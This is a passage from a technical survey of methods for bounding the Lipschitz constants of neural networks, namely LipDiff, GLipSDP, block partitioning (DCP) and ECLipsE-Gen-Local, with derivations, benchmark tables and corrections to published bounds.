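- an MNIST classifier with one hidden layer, 203,530 parameters and 97% accuracy,
- an MNIST classifier with one convolutional and two fully connected layers, 314,982 parameters and 98% accuracy,
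- a CIFAR-10 classifier with three convolutional and three fully connected layers, 1,344,298 parameters and 80% accuracy.

The paper lists 128 hidden neurons for the first network, but the network's parameter count and matrix size both imply 256. The table includes two more MNIST networks. All bounds are for a single class score.

| Network | Product bound | LipSDP | LipDiff with Lanczos | LipDiff with exact eigenvalues |
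|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 256 hidden neurons | 9.31 | 4.82 (55 s) | 4.90 (29 s) | 4.86 (19 s) |
| MNIST, 512 hidden neurons | 9.27 | 4.87 (215 s) | 4.93 (66 s) | 4.89 (42 s) |
| MNIST, two layers of 512 | 17.29 | 7.43 (649 s) | 7.76 (238 s) | 7.51 (129 s) |
| MNIST, convolutional | 24.79 | out of memory | 14.76 (179 s) | 13.08 (559 s) |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 35.45 | out of memory | 14.82 (46 min) | 18.52 (10-hour limit) |

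On the three networks that LipSDP could handle, LipDiff with exact eigenvalues came within about 1% of the LipSDP bound. With Lanczos estimates, the gap was up to 4%. In the example runs in Wang and colleagues' code repository, the standard solver gave a bound of 4.82 in 47 seconds for the MNIST network with 203,530 parameters, and LipDiff gave 4.98 in 10 seconds.

Exact eigenvalues worked better on small networks, but on CIFAR-10 they were so slow that the run reached the 10-hour limit before matching the Lanczos version. Much of the Lanczos version's speed came from skipping the zeros in C. The same computation with a dense matrix took seven hours instead of 46 minutes.

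These results don't show how far the bounds are from the true constants. For the MNIST network with 256 hidden neurons, the largest gradient at 500,000 random inputs was 1.57, about a third of the LipSDP bound. Wang and colleagues doubt that this many samples is enough to come close to the maximum in 784 dimensions.

LipSDP ran out of memory on a matrix with only 4,021 rows. The way the software passed the problem to the solver may have contributed, since Fazlyab and colleagues had used the same solver on a network with 3,000 neurons.

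LipDiff needed 118 MB of memory for the smallest network in the table (1,041 matrix rows), 2.6 GB for the convolutional MNIST network (4,021 rows) and 60 GB for the CIFAR-10 network (22,529 rows). Memory use grew roughly with the number of matrix entries. The paper calls this growth linear in the size of the constraint, which is true only if size means entries rather than rows. These figures understate what the Lanczos method could save, because the tested code also kept the full matrix C to compute exact eigenvalues. A method that never stores C should need much less memory.

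### The parts of AlexNet that LipDiff bounded

AlexNet, a classifier for the ImageNet dataset, has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Wang and colleagues used LipDiff to bound the last three convolutional layers and the fully connected layers separately, rather than the whole network. They planned to multiply the results, as in the split version of LipSDP.

| Part of AlexNet | Rows of C | Product bound | LipDiff | Reduction |
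|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last three convolutional layers | 140,609 | 2,886.73 | 2,354.77 | 18% |
| Three fully connected layers, one class | 17,409 | 67.77 | 22.41 | 67% |

Together, these reductions lower the product bound for AlexNet by 73%. The first two convolutional layers contribute the same factor to both bounds, so they don't affect this percentage. The paper does not give a Lipschitz bound for the complete network. The two LipDiff values alone multiply to about 53,000, so a complete bound would probably still be too large to certify useful perturbation sizes.

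The value for the convolutional layers is also not a proven bound. Storing C in double precision would take 158 GB, twice the memory of one GPU, and Wang and colleagues could not compute its exact eigenvalue, so they estimated it with 9,200 Lanczos steps. They give no bound on the error, though the estimate may well be accurate. Without this value, the proven reduction would be the 67% from the fully connected layers.

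### Failure on deep random networks

Xu and Sivaranjani call the LipDiff results in their ECLipsE experiments inadmissible. The LipDiff bounds were 10 to 100 times the product bound for moderately deep networks and 10⁴ to 10⁶ times the product bound for networks with 50 layers.

Their tables show more mixed results. With 80 neurons per layer, LipDiff's value was 1.7 times the product bound at 20 layers, 156 times at 30, about 5 times at 50 and 19 times at 75. At 100 layers, LipDiff exceeded the 15-minute limit. The next table shows the networks with 50 layers.

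| Neurons per layer | Product bound | LipDiff ÷ product bound | ECLipsE-Fast ÷ product bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49.7 | 118,628 | 0.62 |
| 40 | 260.8 | 2,635,013 | 0.74 |
| 60 | 0.013 | 23.5 | 0.81 |
| 80 | 0.057 | 5.5 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 46.5 | 10,623 | 0.85 |

If the eigenvalues were accurate, these values are still valid upper bounds, but useless ones. They also conflict with the claim that LipDiff is always at least as good as the product bound. A run that starts from the product bound and keeps its best value cannot end above it, apart from numerical error, however early it stops. Stopping too early therefore cannot alone explain the results.

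Xu and Sivaranjani don't explain the failure or report the starting point, step size or number of iterations they used for LipDiff. They may have used a random start, which produced similarly poor results on Wang and colleagues' own convolutional networks. The example command in the repository selects the product-bound start with an explicit option, which a user could miss. Alternatively, the optimization may have moved away from a good start and the program returned the last value.

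The size of the penalty could make either problem worse. The factor ρ is at least the square of the product bound through any hidden layer. In the network with 40 neurons per layer, the output matrix has a norm of at most 1.8, so the product bound through the last hidden layer is at least 145 and ρ is at least 21,000. An eigenvalue of 0.1 would add more than 1,000 to the bound. This fits the table, where the three networks with large product bounds have the three largest ratios.

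Very small product bounds could cause a different problem. Adam's first steps change every unknown by roughly the step size, whatever the unknown's size. For the network with 60 neurons per layer, ζ would start at 0.026, while Wang and colleagues used step sizes of 0.04 to 0.06 in their experiments, so a single step could change ζ by more than its starting value. The right multipliers can also differ by orders of magnitude between layers, so no single step size suits all of them. Rescaling the weights and unknowns might help. These explanations are inferences that nobody seems to have tested.

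Wang and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Bin Hu, a co-first author of the LipDiff paper, returned to the subject with Usman Syed in 2025. They cite LipDiff as progress but still consider LipSDP-based methods much less scalable than the product bound, and they do not discuss the reported failure.

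## Using the structure of convolutional layers

LipDiff runs on convolutional networks, but it still needs a multiplier for every output value of every layer. A convolution applies the same few weights at every position of an image, and two research groups have used this repetition to make LipSDP smaller. The first group treats a convolution as a dynamical system whose matrices don't grow with the image. The most general version of this method, GLipSDP, took 98 seconds on a laptop to bound an 18-layer convolutional residual network, but the bound was 362 million. The second group cuts the image into overlapping blocks and bounds each block separately. Their rule for combining these bounds can give a value below the true Lipschitz constant, so it needs a correction.

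### The size of an unrolled convolution

Applying LipSDP to a convolutional layer requires *unrolling* the layer into an ordinary weight matrix with one row per output value and one column per input value. For example, a 3-by-3 convolution with 16 input and 16 output channels on a 32-by-32 image, zero-padded to preserve the image size, becomes a 16,384-by-16,384 matrix.

| | Size |
|---|---|
| Weights in the kernel | 2,304 |
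| Input values, and output values | 16,384 each |
| Entries in the unrolled matrix | 268 million |
| Nonzero entries | 2.26 million |

Fewer than 1% of the entries are nonzero, and each weight appears almost 1,000 times. LipSDP's constraint for this one layer has at least 32,768 rows and 16,384 multipliers. Doubling the image's height and width quadruples both numbers, even though the kernel stays the same.

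### A convolution as a small dynamical system

Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2022), in *Lipschitz constant estimation for 1D convolutional neural networks*, avoid unrolling for one-dimensional signals such as audio. They treat the position i along the signal as time. A kernel of length 3 computes each output from the current input and the two before it, so a system that remembers two inputs can do the same calculation:

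x_{i+1} = A x_i + B u_i, y_i = C x_i + D u_i + b.

The vector u_i is the input at position i, with one entry per channel, and the state x_i stores the earlier inputs that the kernel uses. A and B shift the stored inputs by one position, while C and D contain the kernel weights. The activation turns y_i into the layer's output w_i. For 16 channels and a kernel of length 3, the state has 32 entries, regardless of the signal's length.

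*Convolutional Neural Networks as 2-D systems* (Gramlich, Pauli and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to images, which need memory in two directions. For the 3-by-3 convolution above, 64 state variables are enough. Half store the two previous inputs along a row, and the other half carry partial sums from one row to the next.

### Passing a gain condition from layer to layer

In 2024, Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer generalized the method to many layer types and called the result GLipSDP. GLipSDP treats the layers themselves as time steps of a larger system and uses dynamic programming, which solves a problem one step at a time while accounting for the possible effects of the remaining steps.

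For two signals at layer k, the relevant quantity is the squared distance between the outputs that the remaining layers produce from them. Working backwards from the last layer would give the exact Lipschitz constant, but this function is as complicated as the network. GLipSDP replaces it with a quadratic upper bound ΔᵀX_kΔ, where Δ is the difference between the two signals. Each layer must satisfy the *gain condition*

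Δ_kᵀ X_k Δ_k ≤ Δ_{k−1}ᵀ X_{k−1} Δ_{k−1}.

With X_0 = γ²I at the input and the identity matrix at the output, chaining these conditions gives ‖Δ_out‖² ≤ γ²‖Δ_0‖², so γ is a Lipschitz bound. *LipKernel* (2024), which uses the same conditions to build networks with a prescribed bound, calls the X_k directional gain matrices. Two neighbouring layers share each X_k, so the bound accounts for which directions a layer amplifies.

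For a convolution, GLipSDP uses the same small matrix X_k at every position. In one dimension, the gain condition follows from the inequality

```
⎡ P − AᵀPA        −AᵀPB          −CᵀΛ    ⎤
⎢  −BᵀPA      X_{k−1} − BᵀPB     −DᵀΛ    ⎥  ⪰ 0
⎣   −ΛC            −ΛD         2Λ − X_k  ⎦
```

where P is a further unknown matrix with no negative eigenvalue, and the diagonal matrix Λ has one multiplier per output channel. From here on, x_i, u_i, y_i and w_i stand for changes between two network inputs. Multiplying the matrix on both sides by the stacked vector (x_i, u_i, w_i) gives

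x_iᵀPx_i − x_{i+1}ᵀPx_{i+1} + u_iᵀX_{k−1}u_i − w_iᵀX_kw_i ≥ 2w_iᵀΛ(y_i − w_i) ≥ 0.

The last step is the slope inequality from LipSDP. Summing over all positions cancels every P term except the first and the last. The first is zero because the memory starts empty, and the last only lowers the left side. This leaves the gain condition for the whole signal, whatever its length.

The matrix has 64 rows for the one-dimensional layer with 16 channels. The corresponding matrix for the 3-by-3 image convolution has 96 rows, compared with at least 32,768 for the unrolled layer.

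A fully connected layer has no state, and its condition reduces to ECLipsE's recursion, up to scaling. GLipSDP solves for all layers jointly, so on fully connected networks it gives the same bound as LipSDP.

To guard against solver tolerance, one can require a small positive margin in each constraint and check the small matrices one by one afterwards.

### Pooling, skip connections and other layers

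GLipSDP covers fully connected, convolutional and strided convolutional layers (which skip positions), average and maximum pooling, flattening, residual layers and state-space model layers. It allows slope-restricted activations and GroupSort, an activation that sorts small groups of values. Batch normalization needs no separate condition because in a trained network it is a fixed rescaling that can be merged into the neighbouring convolution.

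A residual layer adds its input back to the result of a small subnetwork:

y = φ(u + W_2 φ(W_1u + b)).

Bounding the two branches separately and adding the results gives 1 + σ_max(W_1)σ_max(W_2), which ignores that the branches can cancel. For example, with ReLU, W_1 = −1, W_2 = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes ReLU(u), which has constant 1, but the separate bounds add up to 2. For eight such layers in a row, multiplying the layer bounds gives 256, while the true constant is still 1.

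GLipSDP puts both branches in one matrix inequality, with a block for the skip connection. In the example, setting both multipliers and both gain matrices to 1 turns the inequality's quadratic form into (u + v − y)² + v², where u, v and y are the changes in the input, the inner neuron and the output. The form is never negative, so GLipSDP proves the exact bound of 1.

*Lipschitz-bounded 1D convolutional neural networks using the Cayley transform* (2023) requires a diagonal gain matrix for any layer that contains maximum pooling, because each channel can take its largest value from a different position. A gain matrix that links two channels would then combine changes from different positions, and the gain condition could fail. For average pooling, the paper multiplies the final bound by the pooling layer's own Lipschitz constant, which is 1/√n for non-overlapping windows of n values.

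### Where the structured program loses tightness

The gain conditions for convolutions hold for signals of any length, so they don't account for the border of the image. For the kernel (1, 1), which adds each value to the one before it, the smallest bound valid for all lengths is 2. For a signal with N positions, the exact constant is 2cos(π/(2N + 1)), which is 1.62 for two positions and 1.998 for 32. The difference is negligible for one layer on a long signal, but it can matter after pooling has shrunk the image to a few pixels.

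Using the same gain matrix at every position can also loosen the bound. This wouldn't happen in a purely convolutional network on an infinite signal, since all positions are alike. But a fully connected layer after the convolutions can weight the centre of the image more heavily than the edges, and a repeated gain matrix can't vary with position to match.

Unrolling the convolutions removes both restrictions, so LipSDP is tighter than GLipSDP wherever it can run.

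### GLipSDP on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The researchers first tested purely convolutional networks trained on MNIST, with 2 to 16 layers and 8, 16 or 32 channels on 14-by-14 images. They used a laptop and the solver MOSEK. LipSDP finished only on the smallest network, which has two layers of 1,568 neurons, where it took more than 5,000 times as long as GLipSDP. It ran out of memory on all the others, the smallest of which had four layers of that size or two layers of twice the size.

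They also compared GLipSDP with the earlier method by Gramlich and colleagues, which uses the structure of the convolutions but keeps one large constraint for the whole network. The two methods gave identical bounds, and GLipSDP's speed advantage grew with the depth of the network.

The second set of tests used complete classifiers. Most were too large for LipSDP, so the researchers split them into pieces and multiplied the bounds for the pieces. The table shows these results next to GLipSDP's results for the whole network, with times in brackets.

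| Network | Accuracy | GLipSDP | GLipSDP, split | LipSDP, split | Product bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 99.0% | 201.5 (126 s) | 237.8 (117 s) | 292.4 (17 s) | 423.7 |
| MNIST, 2 convolutional + 2 fully connected layers | 96.0% | 7.04 (909 s) | 10.46 (329 s) | 9.63 (7,344 s) | 16.06 |
| MNIST, 4 + 3 layers | 99.2% | out of memory | 556,400 (2,659 s) | 13.2 million (638 s) | 16.2 million |
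| MNIST, fully connected residual, 18 layers | 97.4% | 7,265 (59 s) | 59,040 (4 s) | 127,800 (1 s) | 443,500 |
| MNIST, convolutional residual, 18 layers | 98.7% | 362 million (98 s) | 606 million (36 s) | 98 million (21.5 hours) | 782 million |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet-5 | 61.2% | 3,183 (152 s) | 3,501 (97 s) | 3,135 (22 s) | 4,876 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 + 2 layers | 68.4% | out of memory | 12.1 million (2.4 hours) | – | 16.9 million |

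Splitting raised the bound much more here than in Xu and Sivaranjani's random networks, where the increase seemed to be only about 2%. For the fully connected residual network, splitting made the GLipSDP bound eight times as high.

For the convolutional residual network, the split LipSDP bound was 3.7 times lower than GLipSDP's despite the cuts, so the restrictions on convolutions matter, but GLipSDP was almost 800 times faster. On the CIFAR-10 version of LeNet-5, split LipSDP was faster and gave a slightly tighter bound, and the researchers suspect that their treatment of maximum pooling is partly responsible.

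Only one of these networks has a bound small enough to certify robustness to perturbations of a useful size. With a gap of 10 between the two highest scores, a bound of 7.04 certifies a radius of 1.0, while a bound of 98 million certifies a radius of less than one ten-millionth. The true Lipschitz constants are unknown, so the large bounds may be due to large constants, loose estimates or both.

GLipSDP's memory problems show that wide convolutions remain difficult. Its matrices don't depend on the image size, but they grow with the number of channels and the kernel size.

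### Dividing the image into blocks

*Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs* (Sulehman and Mu, 2024) keeps the unrolled matrices but makes them smaller. Its method, dynamic convolutional partition (DCP), cuts the network into groups of consecutive layers and multiplies the groups' bounds, as Fazlyab and colleagues did. It also divides the output image of each group into a d-by-d grid. Each block depends on only part of the input image, so the block and the neurons leading to it form a smaller network. LipSDP, or any other method, can bound these smaller networks in parallel.

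For example, two layers of 5-by-5 filters with one channel turn a 28-by-28 image into a 20-by-20 one. The table lists estimates of the work based on the cube of the matrix size.

| Grid | Blocks | Rows per LipSDP matrix | Total work | Most blocks that share one input pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No division | 1 | 1,360 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 × 2 | 4 | 520 | 22% | 4 |
| 5 × 5 | 25 | 208 | 9% | 9 |
| 20 × 20 | 400 | 106 | 19% | 81 |

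Very small blocks reduce the memory needed for each program but increase the total work, because the blocks overlap more. When the filters don't extend past the image border, equal-sized blocks have identical weights, so a single program bounds them all, which avoids most of this work.

If L_ij is the Lipschitz bound of block (i, j), Sulehman and Mu combine the blocks with the rule

L ≤ (Σ L_ij⁴)^{1/4}.

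The proof starts by bounding the squared change in the output by Σ L_ij²‖Δ_ij‖², where Δ_ij is the change in the part of the input that block (i, j) uses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most the square root of Σ L_ij⁴ times the square root of Σ‖Δ_ij‖⁴. The second square root is at most Σ‖Δ_ij‖², which the proof treats as the squared change in the whole input.

### Correcting the combination rule

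The last step holds only if the blocks use separate parts of the input. When these parts overlap, Σ‖Δ_ij‖² counts a shared pixel once for every block that uses it. The theorem's bound therefore applies to a different network, where each block has its own copy of the shared pixels and the copies can change independently.

The published rule fails for a 2-by-2 filter whose weights are all 1, applied to a 3-by-3 image. Each of the four output pixels is a sum of four inputs, so each one-pixel block has Lipschitz constant 2. The rule gives 64^{1/4} ≈ 2.83 for the whole layer, but the true constant is 3.

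The first step of the proof still leads to a valid rule, which sums L_ij² over the blocks that use each input pixel and takes the square root of the largest sum. In the counterexample, all four blocks use the centre pixel, so this rule gives √16 = 4. A simpler rule, the square root of the sum of all L_ij², is also valid but can be looser.

This correction affects the published results because they all use the original rule. Sulehman and Mu ran DCP with LipSDP-Neuron on a 20-core machine with 120 GB of memory. From smaller runs, they estimated that LipSDP would reach the memory limit at about 1,800 matrix rows, so they kept every program below 1,400.

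| Network | Layer sizes after unrolling | Product bound | DCP, published rule | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 convolutional layers | 784, 2,880, 2,000, 50 | 91.31 | 65.84 | 864 s |
| CIFAR-10, 5 convolutional layers | 3,072, 4,500, 3,920, 3,380, 2,880, 2,420, 50, 100 | 373 million | 1.48 million | 445 s |

The correction removes the improvement for the MNIST network. The largest program for this network had 1,304 rows, exactly the number that a 2-by-2 grid of equal blocks would need. Such blocks all have the same bound L. The published rule combines these bounds into √2·L, but the valid rule gives 2L. The corrected bound would be about 93.1, slightly above the product bound.

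For the CIFAR-10 network, the published value is 252 times lower than the product bound. The correction probably multiplies it by at most about 2 for each group of layers, so most of this improvement should remain.

### Block size and tightness

Sulehman and Mu also measured how the partition affects the bound, mostly on networks with random weights. These comparisons use the published rule too, so they show trends rather than proven bounds:

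- For seven convolutional layers with 1 to 14 channels, a 2-by-2 grid cut the solving time by 55% on average compared with cutting only between layers. The estimates were similar.
- For a ten-layer block on 64-by-64 images, coarser grids gave tighter estimates. All were below the product bound of 7.05.
- When they divided a 24-by-24 output into a 3-by-3 grid, uneven blocks gave the tightest estimates but took the longest.
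- Cutting the network into more groups of layers generally made the estimate looser.

On three small two-layer networks that LipSDP could handle whole, the DCP values were 21 to 28% higher than LipSDP's. This comparison is hard to interpret because LipSDP's bounds of 0.85, 0.63 and 0.64 are lower than expected. Sulehman and Mu had orthogonalized the weight matrices, and if the rows of both unrolled matrices were orthonormal, the true Lipschitz constant would be exactly 1. They suspect approximation error in the semidefinite program, but relaxing the problem can only raise the bound, so the weights may not have been fully orthogonal.

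### Layers without a bound

DCP divides only the convolutional part of a network. Sulehman and Mu leave pooling, skip connections, self-attention and equilibrium networks, whose output is the solution of an equation, to future work. GLipSDP covers pooling and skip connections, but neither method covers self-attention, the central layer of transformers. Standard dot-product self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, so any bound can hold only on a limited set of inputs.

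## Tighter bounds over a limited input region: ECLipsE-Gen-Local

Restricting a bound to a limited set of inputs can also make it much tighter. Certifying the prediction for one image only requires a bound that holds near that image, where many neurons stay either on or off. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, which Xu and Sivaranjani released in October 2025 and published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, uses this information in ECLipsE's layer-by-layer procedure.

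On a random network with 30 layers, the tightest version gave a bound of 1.8 million for a ball of radius 5 and 0.0015 for a ball of radius 1/3,125. The smaller bound matches the gradient norm at the centre. The advantage over global bounds is much less reliable for larger regions. With radius 1, the global LipSDP-Neuron bound was tighter on 11 of 20 small networks.

### Neurons that cannot switch

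The toy network computes ReLU(2u) + 2 ReLU(v). In the ball of radius 1/2 around (−1, 0), the first neuron's input, 2u, stays between −3 and −1, so that neuron is always off. The second neuron's input, v, stays between −1/2 and 1/2, so that neuron can switch on or off. Inside the ball, the function is therefore just 2 ReLU(v), and its Lipschitz constant is 2 instead of the global 2.83.

LipSDP misses this because it allows every slope to lie anywhere in [0, 1]. If a neuron's input stays in a range [a, b], its slope can only lie between the smallest and largest slopes of the activation on that range:

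| Activation | Range below zero | Range above zero | Range containing zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | [0, 0] | [1, 1] | [0, 1] |
| Leaky ReLU with slope 0.01 | [0.01, 0.01] | [1, 1] | [0.01, 1] |
| ELU | [eᵃ, eᵇ] | [1, 1] | [eᵃ, 1] |

The largest slope of tanh is 1 whenever the range contains zero, but the formula printed in the paper doesn't account for this case. For the range [−1, 1] it gives 0.42, which could lead to an invalid bound. None of the reported experiments use tanh.

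Before ECLipsE-Gen-Local, *Neural network training under semidefinite constraints* (2022) defined slope restriction over a limited set of values, but it uses one interval for the whole network, as Fazlyab and colleagues did. A shared interval has to cover every neuron, so it widens to [0, 1] if even one ReLU can switch between inactive and active. ECLipsE-Gen-Local avoids this by giving each neuron its own interval.

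### The recursion with nonzero lower slopes

If a neuron's slope lies in [α, β], the changes a and b that enter and leave its activation satisfy

(b − αa)(βa − b) ≥ 0.

For α = 0 and β = 1, this is LipSDP's inequality b(a − b) ≥ 0. If α = β, the left side is −(b − αa)², which is nonnegative only when b = αa, so the neuron acts as a fixed linear factor.

Multiplying out the general inequality produces the term −αβa², which LipSDP's original inequality doesn't have. Because the change a equals the neuron's weight vector times the change in the previous layer's output, this term puts the multipliers of layer k into the matrix block for layer k − 1.

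Nonzero lower slopes break the original ECLipsE recursion, for which Xu and Sivaranjani assumed a lower slope of zero. ECLipsE eliminates layer k − 1 before choosing Λ_k, but in this case the block it must eliminate already contains Λ_k.

The generalized recursion delays part of the elimination. Let A_k and B_k be diagonal matrices with the lower and upper slopes of layer k, and let S_k = A_k + B_k. In the notation used for ECLipsE, starting from M_1 = I, each layer takes two steps:

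X_k = M_k + 2W_kᵀ A_k Λ_k B_k W_k,

M_{k+1} = 2Λ_k − Λ_k S_k W_k X_k⁻¹ W_kᵀ S_k Λ_k.

M_k depends only on earlier layers, so the algorithm can still pass it forward. X_k adds the part that depends on the current multipliers. When all the lower slopes are zero, X_k equals M_k, and if the upper slopes are also 1, the recursion is the same as the old one. The final bound follows from M_{l+1} as before.

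For given slope intervals, this decomposition is exact. Narrowing any interval never raises the optimum of the full semidefinite program. The new method keeps ECLipsE's greedy choice of multipliers, however, and the same guarantee doesn't hold for the bound that choice produces.

### The loop from layer to layer

The slope intervals depend on the range of each neuron's input, and the algorithm finds these ranges as it goes. For a ball with centre z and radius δ, it does the following at layer k:

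1. It runs z through the network to find the value v_j that enters each neuron j.
2. It computes a Lipschitz bound L_j for the map from the network's input to that value. L_j² is the j-th diagonal entry of W_k M_k⁻¹ W_kᵀ.
3. The neuron's input must then lie between v_j − δL_j and v_j + δL_j, which determines its slope interval.
4. It chooses the multipliers Λ_k using these intervals.
5. It computes M_{k+1} and passes it to the next layer.

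Step 2 works because L_j measures how far the ellipsoid defined by M_k extends along the neuron's weight vector. One matrix computation gives the bounds for all neurons in the layer.

In the first layer, L_j is the length of the weight vector and the range is exact. For the toy network, L_1 = 2 and L_2 = 1, which gives the ranges −2 ± 1 and 0 ± 1/2 found above. Valid ranges give valid slope intervals, which give a valid M_2, which in turn gives valid ranges for the second layer. By induction, the final bound is valid for every pair of inputs in the ball.

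If every neuron in a layer has a fixed slope, the layer is linear on the ball. The algorithm then merges it exactly with the next layer by multiplying the weight matrices.

### Three ways to choose the multipliers

The most accurate variant, Local-Acc, has a multiplier for each neuron and solves a small semidefinite program at each layer:

maximize c subject to

```
⎡ 2Λ_k − c·W_{k+1}ᵀ W_{k+1}          Λ_k S_k W_k          ⎤
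⎣       W_kᵀ S_k Λ_k          M_k + 2W_kᵀ A_k Λ_k B_k W_k ⎦  ⪰ 0
```

As in ECLipsE, this minimizes the bound for the network through W_{k+1}. The lower right block now has one row per neuron in the previous layer, so the matrix in the first program has a row for every input. For an MNIST network with 128 neurons in its first hidden layer, that matrix has 912 rows, compared with 256 in the original ECLipsE.

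Local-Fast solves the same program with one multiplier per layer, which leaves only two unknowns, λ and c. Despite its name, it still needs a semidefinite solver and is not a local version of ECLipsE-Fast.

Local-CF is the closed-form variant. It first widens every nonnegative slope interval [α, β] to [0, β], which removes the extra term from X_k. It then sets

λ_k = 1/σ_max(B_k W_k M_k⁻¹ W_kᵀ B_k).

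With ReLU, this formula can give a tighter bound when neurons are always off but not when they are always on, because it widens the slope range of an always-on neuron from [1, 1] back to [0, 1].

The variants give these bounds for the toy network:

| Method | Bound |
|---|---|
| LipSDP-Neuron, all inputs | 2.83 |
| ECLipsE-Fast, all inputs | 3.63 |
| Local-CF | 2.12 |
| Local-Fast | 2.12 |
| Local-Acc | 2.001 |
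| Exact constant in the ball | 2 |

With separate multipliers, the squared bound is 1/(2λ_1) + 4/(2λ_2 − λ_2²). The best λ_2 is 1, but λ_1 has no best value because raising it always lowers the bound. Multipliers that can grow without limit cause numerical problems, so Local-Acc leaves neurons with fixed slopes out of the program and gives them a large multiplier afterwards. In the experiments, this multiplier was 100 times the average of the others. Using the same factor here gives the 2.001 in the table.

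Xu and Sivaranjani prove that all three variants can always continue to the next layer if no neuron's lower and upper slopes have opposite signs. Under this condition, X_k is at least as large as M_k. Setting every multiplier to 1/σ, where σ is the largest eigenvalue of S_k W_k M_k⁻¹ W_kᵀ S_k, then keeps M_{k+1} positive definite. ReLU, leaky ReLU, ELU, sigmoid and tanh always meet the condition.

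SiLU, one of the activations the paper lists as a reason to generalize ECLipsE, does not always meet this condition because its slope ranges from about −0.1 to 1.1. When it doesn't, the closed form no longer applies, but the two semidefinite programs are still feasible because small enough multipliers always work.

A solver can still return multipliers that slightly violate the constraint. The code checks the matrix after each program and, if the check fails, uses multipliers from one of the simpler variants.

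### Small networks: local bounds against global ones

The first experiments used 20 random ReLU networks with 5 inputs, 2 outputs, 5 to 25 layers, and 10 to 60 neurons per layer. The input region was a ball of radius 1. The table shows results for the networks with 40 neurons per layer, and computation times for the deepest one. GeoLIP is the semidefinite method of Wang, Prakriya and Jha.

| Method | 5 layers | 10 layers | 15 layers | 20 layers | 25 layers | Time |
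|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 24.3 | 81.7 | 1,209 | 5,187 | 24,404 | – |
| LipSDP-Neuron | 3.77 | 1.95 | 3.91 | 3.19 | 2.11 | 98 s |
| GeoLIP | 9.32 | 5.26 | 10.1 | 8.93 | 5.64 | 96 s |
| ECLipsE | 4.94 | 3.56 | 9.17 | 10.6 | 8.98 | 29 s |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 8.69 | 8.76 | 33.5 | 50.8 | 75.1 | 0.04 s |
| Local-Acc | 4.57 | 2.07 | 6.21 | 0.17 | 1.32 | 44 s |
| Local-Fast | 5.43 | 3.67 | 10.8 | 9.75 | 10.1 | 23 s |
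| Local-CF | 7.89 | 7.80 | 31.8 | 42.8 | 62.4 | 0.3 s |

The paper describes Local-Acc as at least as tight as LipSDP-Neuron, but in its own results Local-Acc was tighter on nine of the 20 networks. It was looser on the other eleven, even though LipSDP-Neuron's bound covers all inputs, not just a limited region. On three networks, Local-Acc was also looser than the original ECLipsE.

The greedy choice of multipliers explains most of this. ECLipsE's bound is 31% above LipSDP-Neuron's at 5 layers and more than four times as high at 25. In the 2024 experiments, the gap was at most about 1%, perhaps because most of those networks' weights had the same sign. On the new networks, local information often only makes up for the looseness that the greedy choice adds.

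### Large networks: very large gains or almost none

The second set had 20 ELU networks with 30 to 70 layers and 60 to 120 neurons per layer. The input region was again a ball of radius 1. LipSDP-Neuron was too slow for these networks, so Xu and Sivaranjani split them into pieces of ten layers and solved the pieces on three processors. The table shows the bounds for 100 neurons per layer, with times in brackets.

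| Layers | LipSDP-Neuron, split | Local-Acc | Local-Fast | Local-CF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.78 (371 s) | 0.0000017 (321 s) | 0.0000090 (54 s) | 8.6 (0.9 s) |
| 40 | 443 (625 s) | 0.000051 (661 s) | 467 (187 s) | 28,903 (1.2 s) |
| 50 | 1,086 (596 s) | 1,902 (796 s) | 2,421 (216 s) | 177,659 (1.7 s) |
| 60 | 5,743 (962 s) | 6,496 (1,109 s) | 13,917 (277 s) | 2.2 million (2.0 s) |
| 70 | 37,483 (862 s) | 11,026 (989 s) | 66,517 (324 s) | 31 million (2.6 s) |

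Local-Acc's bound is 8.6 million times lower than the split LipSDP bound at 40 layers but 75% higher at 50 layers. The results for all 20 networks divide in the same way. Local-Acc's bound is below 0.01 on twelve of them, and on the other eight it is between one seventh of and about twice the split LipSDP bound.

A feedback effect between layers can produce such jumps. Narrow ranges lead to narrow slope intervals, which lower the Lipschitz estimates and make the next ranges narrower still. If the ranges become too wide at some layer, the slope intervals widen too, and the ranges keep growing. Small differences in the early layers can therefore lead to very different final estimates. At 40 layers, the estimates from Local-Acc and Local-Fast differed by a factor of about nine million for the same network and input ball.

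A global LipSDP bound can be tighter than these local bounds if LipSDP can handle the whole network. GLipSDP, which gives the LipSDP-Neuron bound for fully connected networks, finished on the networks with 60 neurons per layer. With 60 layers, its bound was 3.4, compared with 55 for Local-Acc, and it took 570 seconds, twice as long as Local-Acc. On wider networks, GLipSDP mostly exceeded the one-hour limit.

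LipDiff failed on deep networks here too. Its values for 70-layer networks were 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ times the product bound, although its values for all 20 small networks were slightly to moderately below that bound.

### Shrinking the region

For three leaky ReLU networks with 128 neurons per layer, Xu and Sivaranjani shrank the input ball around a fixed centre. The gradient norm at the centre is a lower bound on the local Lipschitz constant. It was 0.235 for the 5-layer network, whose product bound was 67, and 0.00154 for the 30-layer network, whose product bound was 31 billion.

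| Radius | 5 layers: Acc | 5 layers: Fast | 5 layers: CF | 30 layers: Acc | 30 layers: Fast | 30 layers: CF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.2 | 13.8 | 23.0 | 1.8 million | 2.2 million | 21 million |
| 1 | 9.18 | 12.5 | 20.7 | 938,200 | 1.8 million | 18 million |
| 1/5 | 1.61 | 6.86 | 15.2 | 84,710 | 660,300 | 12 million |
| 1/25 | 0.946 | 3.29 | 11.5 | 0.00903 | 67,540 | 6.0 million |
| 1/125 | 0.304 | 0.824 | 10.9 | 0.00211 | 0.00693 | 2.7 million |
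| 1/625 | 0.235 | 0.235 | 10.3 | 0.00221 | 0.00284 | 1.3 million |
| 1/3,125 | 0.235 | 0.235 | 10.3 | 0.00154 | 0.00154 | 600,800 |

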